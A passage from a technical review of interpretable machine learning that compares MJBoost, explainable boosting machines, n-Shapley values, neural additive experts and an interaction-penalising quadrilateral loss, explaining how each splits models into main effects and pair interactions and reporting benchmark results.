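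For a pair surface, t is the sum of two inner curves. Because the model is a sum of units, adding the units' main effects and pair surfaces gives those of the whole model. Cheon and colleagues call the result exact because the computation uses no random sampling, but it rounds the inner sums to a grid of 2,048 steps.

Completeness holds as long as the remainder is included. Separability does not hold for a feature that has any interaction, as in a GA2M.

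### Tests with known interactions

Cheon and colleagues first tested MJBoost on artificial data with eight features, the first few of which determined the outcome. The errors in this table are relative to the standard deviation of the true function, so always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1. The readable part is the MJBoost model without its remainder.

| True function | Features involved | True share of remainder | MJBoost | Readable part | EBM |
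|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of a sum | 3 | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Exponential of a sum | 6 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| Sine of a sum | 3 | 0.88 | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Sine of a sum | 6 | 0.94 | 0.091 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Product | 3 | 1.00 | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product | 6 | 1.00 | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

An EBM models interactions between at most two features, so it could not have done much better on these functions. The exponential and the sine also favour MJBoost, because each is exactly one Kolmogorov–Arnold unit. A product of features that can be positive or negative needs several units, and MJBoost's error on such a product grows quickly with the number of features.

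In the first row, the remainder accounts for only 3% of the variance, but dropping it makes the error about eleven times as large. Variance is a squared quantity, so losing 3% of it causes an error of √0.03, or about 17% of the standard deviation, compared with less than 2% for the full model.

The measured shares were within 0.04 of the true shares for up to six features with the exponential and the sine, and for up to four with the product. For the product of six features, the split assigned 5% of the variance to main effects and 13% to pairs, although the true function has neither. The split describes the fitted model, so it can be wrong about the data when the model fits poorly.

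### Accuracy on real data

On the 35 regression tasks of the public benchmark OpenML-CTR23, MJBoost had a significantly lower error than the EBM on 21, a higher error on two, and tied with it on 12. Cheon and colleagues report a geometric mean reduction in RMSE of 29.1%, but a few very large reductions, such as 94% on a ship propulsion task, raise this average well above the median of 6%.

LightGBM, a boosted-tree package, had the best average rank of the three models, 1.49, compared with 1.80 for MJBoost and 2.71 for the EBM. MJBoost and LightGBM were tuned by cross-validation, while the EBM used its default settings, so tuning may explain some of the EBM's deficit. Five of the 35 tasks came from the data Cheon and colleagues used to develop MJBoost. Without those five tasks, the result is 17 wins, 11 ties and two losses.

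The paper is a preprint, and all these comparisons come from the method's developers. They have released the software but plan to release the scripts that produced the results only with the final paper.

MJBoost and the EBM performed about equally well on 32 binary classification tasks. Mean AUC was 0.893 for MJBoost and 0.895 for the EBM. MJBoost had the lower average log-loss, which penalises confident but wrong probabilities, on 17 tasks. But only three of those wins were statistically significant, compared with eight of its losses, so calling the two equal may slightly favour MJBoost.

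### How much of the model is readable

For each of the 35 regression tasks, Cheon and colleagues split one fitted model into main effects, pair effects and a remainder. The main and pair effects together explained a median of 99.2% of the variance in the predictions, and dropping the remainder raised the test error by a median of 4.1%.

In the model for house prices in King County, around Seattle, they explained 99.4%. The full model had an RMSE of $100,200, compared with $104,100 for its readable part and $105,300 for the EBM. The plots show, for example, that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 in the north of the county and $268,000 further south. However, the model has 21 features, so there are 21 curves and up to 210 pair surfaces. Unlike an EBM, MJBoost doesn't limit the number of pairs, and a reader has to decide which surfaces are small enough to ignore.

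Dropping the remainder can greatly reduce accuracy even when it has only a small share of the variance. If it has 0.8% of the variance, dropping it adds an error of about 9% of the standard deviation. This hardly matters if the full model has an error of 30%, because the two combine to about 31%. But if the full model's error is 1%, the total rises to about 9%.

Something like this happened on a task about video game frame rates, where dropping the remainder made the error about 21 times as large. Judging by the average error over all test folds, the readable part probably still explained more than 99% of the variance, but its error was about three times the EBM's.

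The airfoil task shows the limit most clearly. The task is to predict the noise of a wing section from five features, including the sound's frequency, the wing's angle and its chord length (the distance from front to back). The plots look physically plausible, with noise peaking near 1 kHz and longer chords being louder at low frequencies and quieter at high ones. But the main and pair effects explain only 84% of the variance in the predictions. On the same test data, the error is 1.10 dB for the full model, 3.41 dB for its readable part and 1.55 dB for the EBM.

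The EBM also consists only of curves and pair surfaces, so the restriction to pairs cannot explain why the readable part does worse. Unlike MJBoost's terms, the EBM's were trained to predict without a remainder. In another test, Cheon and colleagues limited every unit to two features from the start, which raised the error on the airfoil data by 65%. Dropping the remainder after training roughly tripled the error. Training a readable model directly is therefore better when that model has to make the predictions. Splitting a larger model is more useful for finding out what the readable model would miss.

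### Averaging as if the features were independent

MJBoost's averages treat the features as independent, which also makes the readable part less accurate. In the earlier example, the function is 1 if two yes-or-no features are both on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each feature is on for half of the people, and the two agree for 80% of them. Averaging as if they were independent gives a constant of 0.25 and main effects of ±0.25. Without the pair term, the prediction is off by 0.25 for everyone, a mean squared error of 0.0625. The best additive model for this population has the same main effects but a constant of 0.40, which reduces the mean squared error to 0.04.

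Impossible combinations of feature values can influence the curves, as they can with the equal weights described earlier. On real data the parts are also correlated, so their shares of the variance may not add up to 100%.

Using the true joint distribution would avoid these problems, but the distribution of S would then depend on the person's age, so the shortcut of convolving the separate features would give the wrong answer. Also, as shown earlier, averages over people of the same age aren't main effects.

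Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, show how to construct the correct parts when features depend on each other. They rescale the features to run from −1 to 1 and build each pair surface from terms of the form

a(x) b(y) / p(x, y)

where a and b are polynomials whose integral over the range is zero, and p is the joint density of the two features. Averaging over y for a fixed x multiplies this term by the density, which cancels the division, and leaves a(x) times the integral of b, which is zero. The pair surface therefore contains no main effect, however strongly the features depend on each other. The analyst only has to estimate how much of each term the model contains.

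The method works for any model, so an analyst could apply it to MJBoost. But the proof requires every combination of feature values to have a density above some positive minimum, so it doesn't cover data in which some combinations are impossible. The analyst would also have to estimate the densities from data, and Ferrere and colleagues leave to later work the theory of how accurate the estimates are.

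### Why deeper KANs are harder

The convolution shortcut also works for an ordinary KAN with one hidden layer, which is likewise a sum of Kolmogorov–Arnold units.

With a second hidden layer, the shortcut fails even if the features are independent. The first layer's nodes use the same features, so the amounts the second layer adds up are not independent.

For example, let x and y each be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. One hidden node computes x + y and another computes x − y. A node in the next layer adds their squares. One square is always 4 and the other 0, so the sum is always 4. A convolution would treat the squares as independent and give 0, 4 or 8 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. If the final curve squares this sum, the true average output is 16, but the convolution would give 24.

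A program could track the joint distribution of all the hidden nodes, but five nodes with 2,048 steps each would need more than 10¹⁶ cells. Analysts can still estimate the main effects and pair surfaces of a deep KAN by averaging its predictions over random samples, as they would for any black box. The split exists for every model, but only some let analysts compute it efficiently without sampling.

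### Shapley values of higher order

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* extends SHAP values to n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features for a single prediction. They equal the usual SHAP values when n is 1. When n is the number of features, they split the function completely into main effects and interactions of every order.

The result can be misleading if n is too low. Suppose the output is x1x2x3, each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, and all three are +1 for the current person. This function has no main effects or pair effects, so the order-three explanation correctly assigns 1 to the three features as a group and 0 to everything else. Ordinary SHAP instead assigns 1/3 to each feature, and the order-two explanation assigns +1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature.

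The paper proves that n-Shapley values recover a model's terms if the model has no interactions above order n. This holds even for dependent features if SHAP uses interventional averaging, which fixes some features at the person's values and draws the rest from the data regardless of those values. Order-two values therefore recover a GA2M in the form that this averaging rule determines.

Completeness is always guaranteed for a single prediction, since the values and the constant add up to the output at every order, but separability still depends on the model.

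Calculating the values directly requires an average for every subset of the features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Estimating them is also difficult. In a test with a checkerboard pattern, enough samples gave a precise estimate of a three-way interaction. A reasonable number of samples was enough to detect a seven-way interaction but not to estimate it precisely. With too few samples, the explanations contained lower-order effects that did not exist.

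### Neural additive experts

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) describes a model that keeps one contribution per feature but lets the other features influence it. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, where a NAM has only one. Each expert computes a curve over that feature. A gate takes all the features as input and sets each expert's weight, and the feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs.

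The contributions and the constant add up to the score, so completeness holds for each prediction. The model is not separable, because a change in one feature can alter the weights for all of them. Still, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a feature's contribution always lies between its lowest and highest expert curves, even for people unlike anyone in the training data.

The plots don't show where in this range a particular person falls. To find out, a reader has to compute the gate, which depends on every feature. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per feature as the complete explanation, but a reader also needs the gate to reproduce a prediction.

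The attribution can also be arbitrary. Their proof that the model can approximate any GA2M constructs xy, for features between −1 and 1, by giving feature x two experts, 2x and −2x. The gate gives them the weights ½ + y/4 and ½ − y/4, so their weighted average is xy. The whole output is then attributed to x, and the contribution of y is zero everywhere. A reader of the plots might conclude that y doesn't matter, although it determines whether raising x raises or lowers the output. Swapping the roles of x and y would give the same predictions but attribute them to y. The range for x is also twice as wide as the range of contributions that can occur.

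A penalty on differences between the experts makes the model more additive. Xiong and colleagues measure additivity as the share of a contribution's variance that its own feature explains, averaged over the features. On Californian house prices, they found:

| Penalty strength | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

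On the same data, XGBoost had an error of 0.443, the best model with pair terms had 0.476, and an EBM without pairs had 0.559. The expert model therefore comes close to XGBoost, but mostly when its additivity is low. At an additivity of 0.897, it has lost about half of its advantage over its fully additive version.

### Training an ordinary network to be additive

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, measures interactions in an ordinary neural network and penalises them during training. The measure applies the earlier comparison of four scores to two records from the data. For feature i, it exchanges the two records' values of that feature and computes

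Q = f(first record) − f(first record after the exchange) − f(second record after the exchange) + f(second record)

For the product xy and the records (1, 3) and (2, −3), exchanging x gives Q = 3 − 6 − (−3) + (−6) = −6. Raising x from 1 to 2 adds 3 when y is 3 and subtracts 3 when y is −3, and Q is the difference between these two effects. Q is zero for every feature and every possible pair of records exactly when the function is additive. Q can also detect interactions in ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere even if the features interact.

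The training procedure minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average of Q². With a small λ of 0.1, a network for Californian house prices lost 91% of its measured interaction, while its mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy. But this was a small network with one hidden layer, and in a network with two hidden layers, setting λ to 1 raised the error by 16%, from 0.282 to 0.328. The measure also gives a lot of weight to extreme combinations that the exchange creates, so the 91% may include many interactions that rarely affect real predictions.

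On small datasets, the penalty can improve accuracy. With λ = 3, the error on wine quality data fell from 0.480 to 0.454, and it fell in all ten training runs. The interactions in the unpenalised network were probably fitting noise.

The penalty also makes simple plots more trustworthy. Analysts often plot a network's output against one feature while holding the others at their averages. If the features interact, the shape of this curve depends on the values at which the others are held. As Q approaches zero, changing those values only shifts the curve up or down, and the curve is then a shape function. On the Californian data, the curve for median income was almost the same at every penalty strength, whereas the curves for latitude and longitude stabilized only at a λ of about 10.

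Completeness and separability are only approximate for the curves of a penalised network, but the analyst can measure how far the network is from being additive. This measurement applies only to combinations like those tested. Di Cecco also warns against choosing λ by accuracy alone. On the Californian data, doing so led to a λ of about 0.06 and lost much of the additivity that the penalty was meant to provide.

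Di Cecco restores the exact guarantees by removing the connections that mix features and retraining the rest as a NAM. The retrained network's error on the Californian data was 0.395, compared with 0.388 for a NAM trained from the start. On these data, the penalised network was more accurate than a NAM only while it kept some of its interactions.
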